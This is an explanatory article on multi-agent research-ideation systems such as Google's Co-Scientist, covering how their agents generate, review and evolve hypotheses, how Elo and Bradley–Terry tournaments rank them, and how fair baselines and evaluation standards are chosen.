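# Multi-agent hypothesis generation and tournament ranking in AI research systems

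## Single-prompt ideation and what multi-agent systems add to it

Multi-agent hypothesis generation divides the work of producing research ideas among several agents built on large language models. Some agents propose ideas, others criticise or rewrite them, and others rank them by comparing them in pairs. The best-known example is Co-Scientist, which Google announced in February 2025 and built on its Gemini models. Several automated systems for machine-learning research choose ideas in a similar way, then write code and run experiments. The alternative is single-prompt ideation, in which a researcher asks one language model once for one or more ideas and takes what it returns.

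*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) illustrates its system with a research goal about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling movement. The scientist wants a new hypothesis about how ALS might arise from phosphorylation (the attachment of phosphate groups to proteins) of the nuclear pore complex, the gateway through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus.

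In single-prompt ideation, the scientist pastes in this goal and asks for five hypotheses, and the model writes all five in one pass. There is no separate step for criticising the hypotheses, revising weak ones or ranking them, so the scientist chooses which to test first.

Co-Scientist starts from the same text and derives criteria from it, such as novelty and experimental feasibility. Its agents then search the literature, draft hypotheses, review them and compare them in simulated debates. They rewrite the leading hypotheses and add the new versions to the tournament. The scientist receives an overview of the hypotheses that ranked highest at the end.

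Here, a research idea, or hypothesis, is a proposed explanation, intervention or method together with a way to test it. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools such as web search, so several agents may be the same model with different instructions. A model's scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. A judge is a model or person that decides which of two ideas is better, or scores a single idea. A tournament ranks ideas through a series of these pairwise comparisons, often using Elo ratings, which rise after a win and fall after a loss, and change more when the result is unexpected. Generating and judging ideas this way uses test-time compute, which is the computation needed to run a model rather than train it.

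### Generation, revision and selection

A system can improve on a single prompt by proposing more ideas (generation), rewriting them (revision) or choosing among them (selection). These effects are easy to confuse because a multi-agent system usually combines all three and evaluations usually report a single final score.

A simple model shows how they differ. Suppose that the quality of a model's ideas follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Generating twenty ideas instead of one leaves the average at μ, although it makes it more likely that a very good idea sits somewhere in the pile. Revision, if it works, raises μ. Selection works on the spread. If a judge scores N ideas and the system keeps the one with the highest score, the expected quality of that idea is

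μ + ρ · σ · m(N),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality (assuming the two are jointly normal), and m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. That maximum is about 1.16 for five ideas, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

A perfect judge who picks one idea out of twenty therefore gains almost 1.9 standard deviations. A judge with a correlation of 0.4 gains about 0.75, and a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality gains nothing, however many ideas there are. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between model judges' scores for originality and novelty and the ratings of human experts, who are themselves fallible. Returns also diminish as the number of ideas grows, so going from five ideas to twenty adds less than the first five did.

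Unlike in this picture, real ideas from the same model resemble each other, so twenty of them may amount to far fewer than twenty independent attempts. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI research systems, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a thousand ideas may each look new compared with the literature and still fall into a handful of templates. Revision can also make an idea more persuasive to a judge without making it any better.

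An experiment that ran both methods on the same task shows how the effects become hard to separate. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) took published papers, gave language models only the earlier literature each paper cites, and asked them to propose what the paper had proposed. In the single-model condition, one call returned five hypotheses, and all five counted. In the multi-agent condition, four different models proposed five hypotheses each, twenty in all. Other models reviewed every candidate, and its proposer could revise it in response. The candidates then competed in Swiss tournaments, which pair entries with similar records over a few rounds, until five remained.

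The winning hypotheses matched the real paper about 2.4 times as often as those from the best single model. Chen and colleagues note that some of this gain may come from selecting the best five of twenty hypotheses instead of keeping all five, rather than from collaboration. The winning hypotheses were also about twice as long as those from single calls, which may have made it easier for the judge to find a match.

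### A ladder of baselines

One way to pull these effects apart is to build up from the simplest method and change as little as possible at each step.

| Comparison | What the step isolates |
|---|---|
| One idea from one prompt | The starting point: the model's first answer |
| Several ideas from one prompt, all kept | Generation: whether a larger batch holds better or more varied ideas |
| Several ideas from one prompt, and one scoring prompt that chooses among them | Selection in its cheapest form |
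| The full multi-agent system | Revision, together with whatever else the scaffold adds, such as literature search, debate and repeated comparisons |
| The full system against a simpler method with equal compute | The way the system organises the work, apart from how much it spends |

The measured benefit of generating several ideas instead of one depends heavily on the measure. An average over all the ideas doesn't rise just because the batch is bigger, but the chance that at least one idea succeeds rises almost automatically with batch size. Chen and colleagues report both kinds of figure for batches of five, and the multi-agent advantage is much smaller when only one idea in the batch has to match.

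Adding a scoring prompt turns the batch into best-of-N, which means generating N candidates and keeping the one a judge prefers. This is the natural alternative to a tournament because it uses the model's judgment without agents, debates or rounds. If best-of-N produces most of the improvement, those additions contribute little. Chen and colleagues' experiment cannot yet settle this, because they leave a single-model best-of-20 control to future work.

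Moving from best-of-N to a full system changes many things at once. Yu and colleagues criticize ideation agents for bundling literature retrieval with several rounds of refinement, which makes it hard to say what either contributes. Their own study breaks the change into smaller steps and uses the same body of literature in every condition. In one condition, the model writes a proposal in a single step. In another, it also receives instructions about creative processes such as analogy. In a third, it develops its idea freely over several rounds. The full system adds formal operations on a graph of concepts from the literature. None of the differences in novelty between the full system and its reduced versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

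The choice of baseline also determines what a comparison can show. *Beyond Brainstorming* (2025) compares groups of agents with a single agent that repeatedly reflects on its own proposal. Both sides revise, so a gain for the group is evidence that additional agents help, but little evidence that revision does. A system may also win only because it receives more literature or a clearer question than its opponent. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026), which studies how to turn a vague human inspiration into a research proposal, uses a plainly prompted model as its main baseline because that model can start from the same vague input. The paper moves AgentLaboratory, a multi-agent research assistant, to an appendix because AgentLaboratory expects an explicit topic.

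The last comparison is compute-matched, meaning that each method can use the same number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or the same amount of money. A system that makes hundreds of model calls should beat one that makes a single call, so doing so is weak evidence that its design is good. A fairer baseline uses the same budget in a simpler way, such as best-of-N with a much larger N or a model that reasons for longer before it answers.

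Many comparisons do not control for compute. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which presents a multi-agent ideation system, compares complete pipelines and states that it does not control for generation costs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their multi-agent method uses more compute and that they have not equalised token budgets. This could matter a good deal, because in Google's own tests, Gottweis and colleagues found newer reasoning models competitive with Co-Scientist while using much less compute.

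A comparison can also equalise the number of candidates, the number of tokens or the money spent. Twenty candidates from a single model match the number in *Reconstruction*, but they use far fewer tokens than twenty candidates that also go through reviews, revisions and matches. With equal tokens, the single model could generate many more candidates. Prices per token differ between models, so equal tokens and equal spending can give different winners.

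### What "a better research direction" can mean

The ladder says which methods to compare. It leaves open how to score them, and the literature uses at least five standards.

The easiest evidence to obtain about an idea is a model judge's preference, which an Elo rating records inside a multi-agent system. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) describes Co-Scientist's Elo as an automatic evaluation with no independent ground truth. Ding and colleagues argue further that a tournament only aggregates its judge's opinions, so it supplies no new kind of evidence about an idea, however many matches it contains.

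Expert preference relies on judges who know the field and can recognise an old idea under a new name or an experiment that no laboratory could run. But they see only a written proposal, so they have to guess how the research would turn out.

*Reconstruction* judges ideas less subjectively, by whether they match ideas that researchers later published. As Ding and colleagues point out, such rediscovery tests need a documented target, so they cannot validate an idea that nobody has had yet. A model may also have seen the target paper in training. Chen and colleagues withheld each paper from the prompt, but this does not remove what a model has already memorised.

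Whether an idea succeeds when someone carries it out is the measure closest to what a working scientist wants, and it takes the most effort to obtain. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each implemented one randomly assigned idea, written by either a human expert or a language model, and spent an average of 103 hours on it. This measure is still noisy, because a good idea can fail through poor implementation.

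Later impact measures whether a direction turned out to matter to the field. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) restricts an idea generator to literature from before June 2023 and searches papers from the following 30 months for close matches to its ideas. Each idea gets the score of its most successful match, with citations weighted at 0.6 and publication at a leading conference at 0.4. An idea without a match scores zero. Jiang concedes that this favours conformity, because a radical idea that nobody pursued in that period scores the same as a worthless one.

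These standards can disagree about the same idea. In Jiang's experiment, a language model proposed a game-theoretic framework for alignment in systems of many agents. The model judge gave it 8.0 out of 10, but it matched no later paper. Another idea, to make a kind of image generator more efficient through cascaded architectures and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), scored 7.33, below the median, but matched a real paper that later received 53 citations. Jiang attributes this to the judge rewarding ambitious framing and penalising ideas that looked incremental. The study used only 200 ideas, one older generating model and one judge. It also matched ideas to papers by textual similarity, so a broad proposal may fail to match for reasons other than its merit.

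Experts can also overrate a system's suggestions. Specialists selected three drugs from Co-Scientist's suggestions for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. None of the three had earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Gottweis and colleagues report that one of them, KIRA6, inhibited several leukaemia cell lines, while the other two, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, had little effect on the cells in which they were tested.

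### Choosing badly and the elicitation argument

Choosing well matters most for research agents that can carry out a project but are poor at judging which one to pursue. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of work up to June 2026, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems are strongest on structured tasks with an external check and much weaker on tasks that call for novelty or scientific judgment. The survey also counts research-level experiments among the fragile areas, so the gap between execution and judgment is one of degree. But the better agents become at execution, the more a poor choice of direction matters. Ding and colleagues observe that an unsound hypothesis can use up an entire experimental run before anyone notices the flaw.

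The model may choose poorly because it lacks the knowledge or judgment to tell a promising direction from an unpromising one, or because it has that ability but doesn't use it when a plain prompt asks for ideas. Getting a model to use an ability it already has, through prompting, scaffolding or light training, is called elicitation.

Multi-agent systems are relevant to this question because they can leave the underlying model unchanged. If the same model chooses research poorly from a single prompt but well inside a scaffold, its poor choices were at least partly due to elicitation. Tests with plain prompts would then underestimate the model, and developers could improve its choice of research without training a new one. This inference depends on three premises.

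One test is whether the gain survives at equal compute. If it doesn't, the improvement may reflect the extra compute, and a simpler method could have produced it. That result would show that dividing the work among agents was not what brought out the model's judgment. The model might still have that judgment, since best-of-N also depends on a judge.

The gain must also come from the model's own judgment, which is hard to establish because scaffolds bring in outside information. Web search supplies facts that the model did not have. In *Reconstruction*, four models from different companies reviewed one another's work, so a weaker model could benefit from a stronger one's opinion. In Co-Scientist's laboratory studies, scientists guided the system and decided which experiments came first. These may be sensible ways to do research, but they make it difficult to attribute a good choice to an ability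 the model already had. A cleaner test would use one model throughout and give the plain prompt the same literature.

Finally, the gain has to show in the results when the ideas are carried out. A system that selects ideas with a model judge will tend to score well with a similar judge, whether or not the ideas are good. Expert approval is stronger evidence but not sufficient. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' scores fell much more after execution for model-generated ideas than for human ideas.

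The premises could also hold for only part of the choice. A scaffold might help a model discard ideas that contradict known results without helping it pick the most fruitful of the sound ideas that remain. An evaluation that reports only an average improvement would not show whether the scaffold helped with one task or both.

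## How Google's Co-Scientist divides the work among agents

Co-Scientist's Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis on its own and discards unsound ones, and a separate Ranking agent compares the rest in pairs to choose among them. The Generation agent drafts hypotheses, the Proximity agent maps how similar they are, the Evolution agent writes improved versions of the top-ranked ones, and the Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms. A Supervisor agent decides which agent runs next.

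Gottweis and colleagues first described this design in a February 2025 preprint, when the system ran on Gemini 2.0. Their peer-reviewed paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. The same day, Google DeepMind announced the paper in *Co-Scientist* (2026), which also introduced Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool that gives individual researchers access to the system. The announcement lists the same agents as the preprint but doesn't specify which Gemini model the tool uses. The preprint's results may not carry over to the tool, since a newer model could change how well every agent performs.

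Google also offers a version for companies and laboratories. Its documentation, Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*, lists three example uses: finding other diseases that an approved drug might treat, identifying new biological targets, and explaining mechanisms. The ALS goal falls under the third.

### From a research goal to a queue of tasks

The ALS goal is to produce a new hypothesis about the phosphorylation of a nucleoporin, one of the proteins that form the nuclear pore complex, along with a detailed mechanism and a feasible experiment. Gottweis and colleagues also allow for much longer goals, with documents of tens of thousands of tokens and hundreds of earlier papers attached.

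After a safety check, the system turns the goal into a research plan configuration, a short specification of the scientist's preferences, the qualities a hypothesis should have and the constraints it must meet.

The system inserts this configuration into the prompts of later agents, so it affects what they write and how they judge hypotheses. If the configuration left out the request for a feasible experiment, for example, the tournament could favour elegant mechanisms that nobody can test. The scientist can correct the criteria at any point.

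The Supervisor then creates a queue of tasks, such as drafting a hypothesis, reviewing one or running a match, and assigns them to worker processes, each of which runs one agent on one task. The workers run asynchronously, so one can review an early hypothesis while another drafts a new one. With more computing power, the system can run more workers without a change in design.

The Supervisor periodically calculates statistics about the run, including how many hypotheses exist, how many still need a review, and how far the tournament has progressed. It also compares the success of new hypotheses from Generation with that of improved ones from Evolution. The Supervisor uses these statistics to set the odds that each agent will run next. If Evolution's versions of the ALS hypotheses kept winning, for instance, Evolution could receive more of the remaining computation.

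The Supervisor saves the state of the run in a context memory, which persists between model calls. Agents can use it to build on earlier work, and the system can restart from it after a failure. The Supervisor also uses its statistics to decide when to end the run.

### How Generation drafts hypotheses

The Generation agent takes the research goal and configuration and returns hypotheses, each with a summary and a category. It can produce hypotheses in four ways.

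The most direct way to generate a hypothesis is through a literature search. The agent searches the web, reads relevant articles and summarises what researchers already know, then drafts a hypothesis that builds on this material. For a research goal about ALS, it might connect a paper about damaged nuclear transport in neurons with another about an enzyme that phosphorylates pore proteins.

The Generation agent can also simulate a debate among experts, with the model writing every part. In the preprint's prompt, the model proposes three different hypotheses in the first turn, then asks questions, looks for weaknesses and suggests improvements in later turns. The discussion usually lasts three to five turns, with a limit of ten, and ends with a single hypothesis. This hypothesis has therefore already gone through some revision and selection before it enters the tournament.

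A third method builds a hypothesis from a chain of assumptions. The agent looks for testable intermediate claims that would lead to a discovery if true. It divides these into smaller claims, then assembles the chain into a complete hypothesis. An ALS chain might run from a change in an enzyme to a change in the pore, and then to the death of a neuron.

In the last method, research expansion, Generation reads the existing hypotheses, the latest research overview and feedback from Meta-review to find directions that the run has not explored. This addresses a model's tendency to produce similar ideas, although the same model determines which directions count as unexplored.

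### Reflection's six reviews

The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It writes a critique of a hypothesis, which other agents can use to compare the hypothesis with others or improve it. Its six kinds of review differ in the resources they use and the errors they can find.

| Review | What Reflection does | What the review is for |
|---|---|---|
| Initial review | Checks correctness, quality, novelty and safety without external tools | Cheaply discarding unsuitable hypotheses |
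| Full review | Repeats the assessment with web search and relevant articles | Finding contradictory evidence and earlier versions of the idea |
| Deep verification | Breaks the hypothesis into assumptions and checks each one separately | Finding a hidden error in a plausible argument |
| Observation review | Compares the hypothesis with findings in published papers | Testing whether it explains existing results |
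| Simulation review | Works through the mechanism or experiment step by step | Finding points where it could fail |
| Recurrent review | Uses earlier reviews and tournament results to adapt the full review | Catching problems that keep coming back |

Deep verification is the most elaborate. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Generation blames an overactive enzyme for adding phosphate groups to a nucleoporin in motor neurons. This slows the movement of TDP-43, a protein that is often missing from the nucleus in ALS, back into the nucleus. The agent could divide this hypothesis into four assumptions:

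- The enzyme is more active in the motor neurons of people with ALS.
- It adds phosphate groups to this nucleoporin.
- The added phosphate groups slow the import of TDP-43.
- A shortage of TDP-43 in the nucleus damages the neuron.

The Reflection agent then breaks each assumption into more basic ones. The second assumption, for example, requires that the enzyme and the nucleoporin meet in the cell and that the nucleoporin has a site where the enzyme can act. The agent rewrites each of these claims to make sense on its own, then checks it independently.

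Separating the claims matters because a reviewer who reads them as one coherent story could easily miss a weak claim or overestimate the chance that they are all true. If the four main assumptions were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, all four would be true only about 41% of the time.

When the Reflection agent finds a false assumption, it assesses whether that assumption is fundamental to the hypothesis. If the enzyme never comes near the nucleoporin, the proposed mechanism fails, but if the experiment relies on an unsuitable antibody, the mechanism could still be right, and a later revision can replace the antibody.

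The observation review checks whether a hypothesis would explain something researchers have already seen. The preprint's prompt tells the model to list the relevant observations from an article and consider whether each has a known cause. The model then chooses one of five verdicts: the observations already have an explanation, other explanations are more likely, the hypothesis supplies a missing piece, the article is neutral, or the observations disprove the hypothesis. This sets a stricter standard for novelty, because a hypothesis gains little from fitting results that already have a good explanation.

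The simulation review is less closely tied to evidence because it relies on a large language model having learned enough about the world to predict how a mechanism or experiment would unfold. The model may have learned enough about familiar biology, but new hypotheses often concern areas where it has little to learn from. The review can suggest where an experiment might fail, but researchers still need to run the experiment.

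According to Google DeepMind, most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses. The agents can search the web and consult ChEMBL, a database of molecules with drug-like properties, and UniProt, a database of proteins. Google DeepMind is also testing the use of AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures, with selected collaborators.

The Reflection agent is hard to classify as generation, revision or selection because it can discard a hypothesis, supply criticism that leads to a better version, and give the Ranking agent more information for a tournament match.

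### How Ranking and Proximity compare hypotheses

The Ranking agent compares two hypotheses, using their reviews and the criteria from the configuration, and returns a winner with a reason. The result changes both hypotheses' Elo ratings. The agent spends more effort on matches between the highest-rated hypotheses.

Ranking uses two forms of comparison. In the simpler one, the model reads both hypotheses and picks the better one in a single turn. The prompt in the preprint includes an instruction to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, since scores from separate reviews may not be comparable. In the longer form, the model is prompted to simulate a panel of experts who discuss the two hypotheses over several turns. The panel considers whether each is correct, useful, detailed and novel before reaching a verdict.

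Gemini writes what all of these experts say, so they don't provide independent opinions as several human reviewers would. They may still help by raising objections before the model chooses. But if Gemini is wrong about nuclear transport, every expert may repeat the error.

Google DeepMind traces the tournament to ideas from AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its programs for playing Go and the video game StarCraft II. In those games the rules determine who wins, and the programs learned from the results by updating their neural networks. In Co-Scientist, a language model chooses the winner instead, and the result does not update the model.

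The Proximity agent builds a graph showing how similar all the hypotheses are to one another in relation to the research goal. It doesn't write or judge hypotheses. The Ranking agent uses the graph to arrange matches between similar hypotheses, so that comparisons can focus on the details that differ. Scientists can also use the graph to browse groups of related ideas and see, for example, that ten hypotheses are variants of one ALS mechanism.

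### Evolution adds and never overwrites

The Evolution agent generates new hypotheses from ones that have done well. It can search the literature to fill a gap in the reasoning, repair an invalid assumption or make an experiment more practical. It can also combine the best parts of several hypotheses, simplify one to make it easier to test, or generate ideas that deliberately differ from the existing ones.

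The Evolution agent adds each improved hypothesis to the tournament as a new entry and leaves the original in, unedited. Gottweis and colleagues chose this design to protect good hypotheses from bad revisions, since the new version must win matches to rise in the ranking.

A simple calculation shows the advantage. Suppose that a revision changes the quality of a hypothesis by an amount that follows a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation s. Overwriting the original gives an average gain of d. Keeping both versions and letting a perfect judge choose gives an average gain of

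d · Φ(d/s) + s · φ(d/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. If revisions make no difference on average (d = 0), this gain is about 0.4s. Even if the average revision makes the hypothesis worse by half a standard deviation, keeping both still gains about 0.2s, because the judge can reject the failures.

If the judge chooses at random, the average gain is d/2, which is worse than overwriting when revisions tend to help. The protection therefore depends on how well the Ranking agent distinguishes a real improvement from a more persuasive description of the same idea. This distinction is especially important because Gemini both writes and judges the revisions.

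Each use of Evolution also adds another candidate, so a rising top score in a Co-Scientist run does not by itself show that Evolution can fix weak ideas.

### Meta-review changes the prompts, not the model

The Meta-review agent summarizes the problems that recur in reviews and debates across the tournament. Its instructions are to draw general lessons and not to assess individual proposals. If many ALS hypotheses failed to explain why the disease affects motor neurons in particular, the summary might include an instruction for later agents to address that question.

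The system appends this feedback to the other agents' prompts in later rounds. Reflection can then check for a problem that an individual review might have missed, and Generation can try to avoid it from the start. Google DeepMind describes this as continuously optimising the system, but the process doesn't train Gemini through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the model's weights stay the same throughout the run. Any improvement has to come from the text the model is given, the tools it can use or the extra computation.

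This feedback can also spread mistakes. If the reviewing agent rejects unusual mechanisms in several reviews because they lack published support, Meta-review may turn that preference into advice for every agent. Later hypotheses would then become more conventional and receive favorable reviews. The tournament would not reveal the problem because it has no external result to check the hypotheses against.

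Meta-review also writes the research overview that the scientist receives. The overview groups the leading hypotheses into research areas, explains why each area matters and suggests experiments. For the ALS goal, one area might cover enzymes that modify the pore, and another might cover the proteins that fail to pass through it. The overview can be written as a Specific Aims page, the summary that opens a grant application to the US National Institutes of Health. Meta-review can also suggest experts who could assess the hypotheses.

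The system outputs an overview at the end of the run. It also writes overviews during the run, which the Generation agent uses to decide where to look next.

### Where scientists intervene

Scientists set the research goal and can refine it after they see early hypotheses. If the system keeps proposing experiments on human tissue, for example, an ALS researcher could restrict it to experiments on cultured cells. Researchers can also direct the system to a particular line of research or a collection of papers.

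Scientists can write their own reviews of hypotheses, which the system uses alongside those from the Reflection agent. They can also enter their own hypotheses, which compete in the tournament under the same rules. The Evolution agent can combine these with the system's ideas. A winning hypothesis may therefore contain a scientist's idea, which makes it harder to attribute a success to the agents alone.

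Co-Scientist's part in the research normally ends with a proposal. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of AI systems that take part in experiments, contrasts Co-Scientist with agents that connect a language model's plans to laboratory tools, including the similarly named but separate system Coscientist.

Google has since begun extending the system beyond proposals. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), Co-Scientist connected to a semi-automated reactor and designed a route for making MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials.

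*Nature* published the Co-Scientist paper alongside one on Robin, another multi-agent system for scientific research. According to Nature Asia, the journal publisher's regional site, both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. In Co-Scientist's case, this means people shape the ideas as well as check them.

### Testing the agents by removing parts

The *Nature* paper also includes ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. They test Reflection's access to web search, the debate prompt that Ranking uses, and Evolution's refinement of hypotheses. Details are in the paper's Methods and Supplementary Note 3. Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't include any results from the ablations, even in summary.

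Each of the three ablations tests a different explanation for the system's performance. Removing search from the Reflection agent can show how much its reviews depend on outside information. If the reviews become much worse, Gemini's own knowledge was not enough, and the full system's benefit comes partly from retrieval.

Replacing the debate prompt with a direct comparison can show whether a longer discussion leads to better choices. A debate uses more tokens than a single verdict, so a small gain from debate might disappear if the direct comparison used the same number of tokens for repeated votes.

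The ablation of the Evolution agent is harder to interpret because refinement also adds candidates. If performance drops without Evolution, the cause could be the smaller pool rather than the lack of refinement. A fair test would replace each refined hypothesis with a new one from the Generation agent, so that the number of candidates stays the same.

The choice of judge matters in all three cases because Elo reflects only the preferences of the system's own judge. Each ablation also removes only one part of the system, so even a large drop would not show whether the full system beats best-of-N at equal compute.

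## How a tournament turns pairwise comparisons into a ranking

A judge who compares two hypotheses only names a winner, so a system with a hundred hypotheses needs a rule for combining many results into one ranking. The system could instead ask the judge to score each hypothesis out of ten, but a model's scores may drift between calls or bunch together around 7 and 8. For this reason, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose an Elo tournament for the automated research system in *EvoScientist*. They argue that pairwise comparisons need no calibrated scores and can give a stable ranking even when individual judgments are noisy. The ranking's stability depends on the number of matches, which hypotheses are paired, and how the system combines the results.

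### Elo ratings, one match at a time

The Elo system comes from chess. It gives every entry a rating and uses the difference between two ratings to predict the result of a match. If hypotheses A and B have ratings a and b, the expected score of A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

This is the predicted chance that A wins. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. After the match, the new rating of A is

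a + K · (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single result can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Chess commonly uses a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, according to Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, a study of Elo ratings for language models.

Suppose two new hypotheses are compared and K is 32, a value chosen for illustration. Both start at 1200, the initial rating Gottweis and colleagues used for Co-Scientist, so each has an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and rises to 1216, while the loser falls to 1184.

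The winner then meets a hypothesis rated 1300. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(84/400)), or about 0.38. If it wins again, it gains 32 × 0.62, or about 20 points, and reaches 1236. If it loses, it drops by only about 12 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

In each match, one hypothesis gains as many rating points as the other loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 as long as every hypothesis starts there, even if each new one is better than the last. Ratings therefore compare hypotheses within a pool but don't measure the pool's overall quality.

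A larger K lets a strong new hypothesis rise faster but also makes every rating noisier. If a judge picked winners at random, ratings would vary around 1200 with a long-run standard deviation of about √(200K/ln 10), which is 53 points when K is 32. The highest-rated of 100 equally good hypotheses would then typically be about 130 points above the average by luck alone.

### Fitting all the matches together

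The Bradley–Terry model uses the same kind of prediction but estimates all the ratings at once. It gives each hypothesis a strength, and if A and B have strengths α and β, the probability that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α)).

The fit finds the strengths that make all the observed results most likely. To convert these to the Elo scale, *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), a paper on rating language models, multiplies each strength by 400/ln 10 and adds 1500, so a one-unit difference in strength equals about 174 Elo points.

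Elo approximates this fit step by step. The log-likelihood of a single match is S · ln E + (1 − S) · ln(1 − E), and its slope with respect to A's strength is S − E, the same quantity that Elo multiplies by K. Each update therefore moves the ratings slightly towards values that fit the latest match better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as stochastic gradient descent, a method that improves a fit using one noisy piece of data at a time, with K as the step size.

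Unlike a Bradley–Terry fit, Elo never goes back to earlier matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1200 and play ten matches, with K set to 32. If A wins the first five and B the last five, A finishes about 50 points behind B. If B wins the first five and A the last five, A finishes about 50 points ahead. A Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal strengths in both cases, because it uses the sum of the matches' log-likelihoods, which doesn't depend on their order.

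Boubdir and colleagues tested how match order affects ratings by simulating 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffling the results. When one model won 60% of the time or more, the ratings were stable. When the win rate was close to 50%, a single ordering could put the weaker model ahead, and a larger K made this worse. Averaging the ratings over at least 100 orderings largely removed the problem. Order could matter more in a hypothesis tournament, because each hypothesis plays far fewer than 1,000 matches and the leading hypotheses may be close in quality.

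Several evaluation projects use a joint fit for this reason. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which ranks generative models, and *SciArena* (2025), which ranks language models on questions about scientific literature, both use Bradley–Terry instead of sequential Elo updates. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) calculates both Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings. *SciArena* also refits the model to 100 random resamples of its comparisons to get a confidence interval for each rating. A scientist could use the same technique to check whether the first hypothesis on a list is clearly ahead of the second.

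Giving more weight to recent matches makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but the text of a hypothesis doesn't change during a tournament. The weighting is partly justified in Co-Scientist, because reviews and feedback accumulate during a run and later verdicts may be better informed. The order of matches still matters if a system acts only on the top result. EvoScientist turns only its highest-rated idea into a full proposal, so a few rating points could decide which project goes ahead.

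In a small tournament, one hypothesis may win every match. A joint fit then keeps improving as that hypothesis's estimated strength grows, so the best estimate is infinite. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* adds a small penalty for extreme strengths, which keeps every estimate finite.

### Cycles that no rating can represent

Elo and Bradley–Terry both assume that one number per hypothesis is enough to predict which hypothesis wins. This fails if a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no single scale can match all three preferences.

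A judge can produce such a cycle without making any random errors. For example, it might rank three hypotheses on three criteria and, in each pair, pick the one that ranks higher on at least two.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A | B | C |
| Feasibility | B | C | A |
| Importance | C | A | B |

Suppose hypothesis A beats B on novelty and importance, B beats C on novelty and feasibility, and C beats A on feasibility and importance. If each pair meets once, Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% chance of either side winning any match, even though the judge would give the same verdicts every time. Elo ranks them, but the order depends on the schedule. If A beats B, then B beats C, then C beats A, C finishes first by a fraction of a point. If the same cycle begins with B against C, A finishes first.

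*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often cycles and similar inconsistencies occur when a model compares answers to everyday instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, these inconsistencies appeared on about 4% of instructions when the three models that wrote the answers differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when the models were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% in both cases. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, was part of the cause. Xu and colleagues reduced this bias by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

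Both judges are old models, and the answers weren't research ideas, so the exact rates may not carry over. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the models being compared. A hypothesis tournament can't average this way, because each match compares one pair of texts. Repeating a match won't remove a cycle that comes from the judge's criteria. Rewording the prompt may not help much either, as *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited success.

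Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has limitations, citing work on cycles, but consider it a good proxy for relative ranking. A few cycles among hypotheses of similar quality would matter little if the scientist reads all of those hypotheses, but more if the system keeps only one.

### How many matches a ranking needs

A round robin compares every hypothesis with every other one. With n hypotheses, this takes n(n − 1)/2 matches, or 4,950 for a pool of 100. Judging each pair in both orders doubles that to 9,900 comparisons.

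A Swiss tournament needs far fewer matches. It pairs hypotheses at random in the first round, then pairs those with similar records in each later round, without eliminating any. With 100 hypotheses, each round has 50 matches, so seven rounds take 350. Seven rounds is a reasonable choice because the number of unbeaten hypotheses falls by about half each round, leaving about one at the end.

Making fewer comparisons makes the ranking less precise. If the best of the 100 hypotheses has an 80% chance of winning each match, it has only a 21% chance of winning all seven. A knockout tournament, which needs just 99 matches, would eliminate it the other 79% of the time. In a Swiss tournament, a hypothesis that loses once still finishes among the five or so with six wins, and further comparisons could separate them. The middle of the ranking is much coarser, since more than half of the entries finish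 with three or four wins, but this matters little if a scientist only wants the best few.

Xu and colleagues compared a round robin with testing every model against the same opponent, which needs fewer comparisons. They fitted Bradley–Terry to the round-robin results and checked both rankings against Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The round robin raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4% on one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% on another. Varied opponents therefore improved the ranking, but the single-opponent ranking was already close to Chatbot Arena's.

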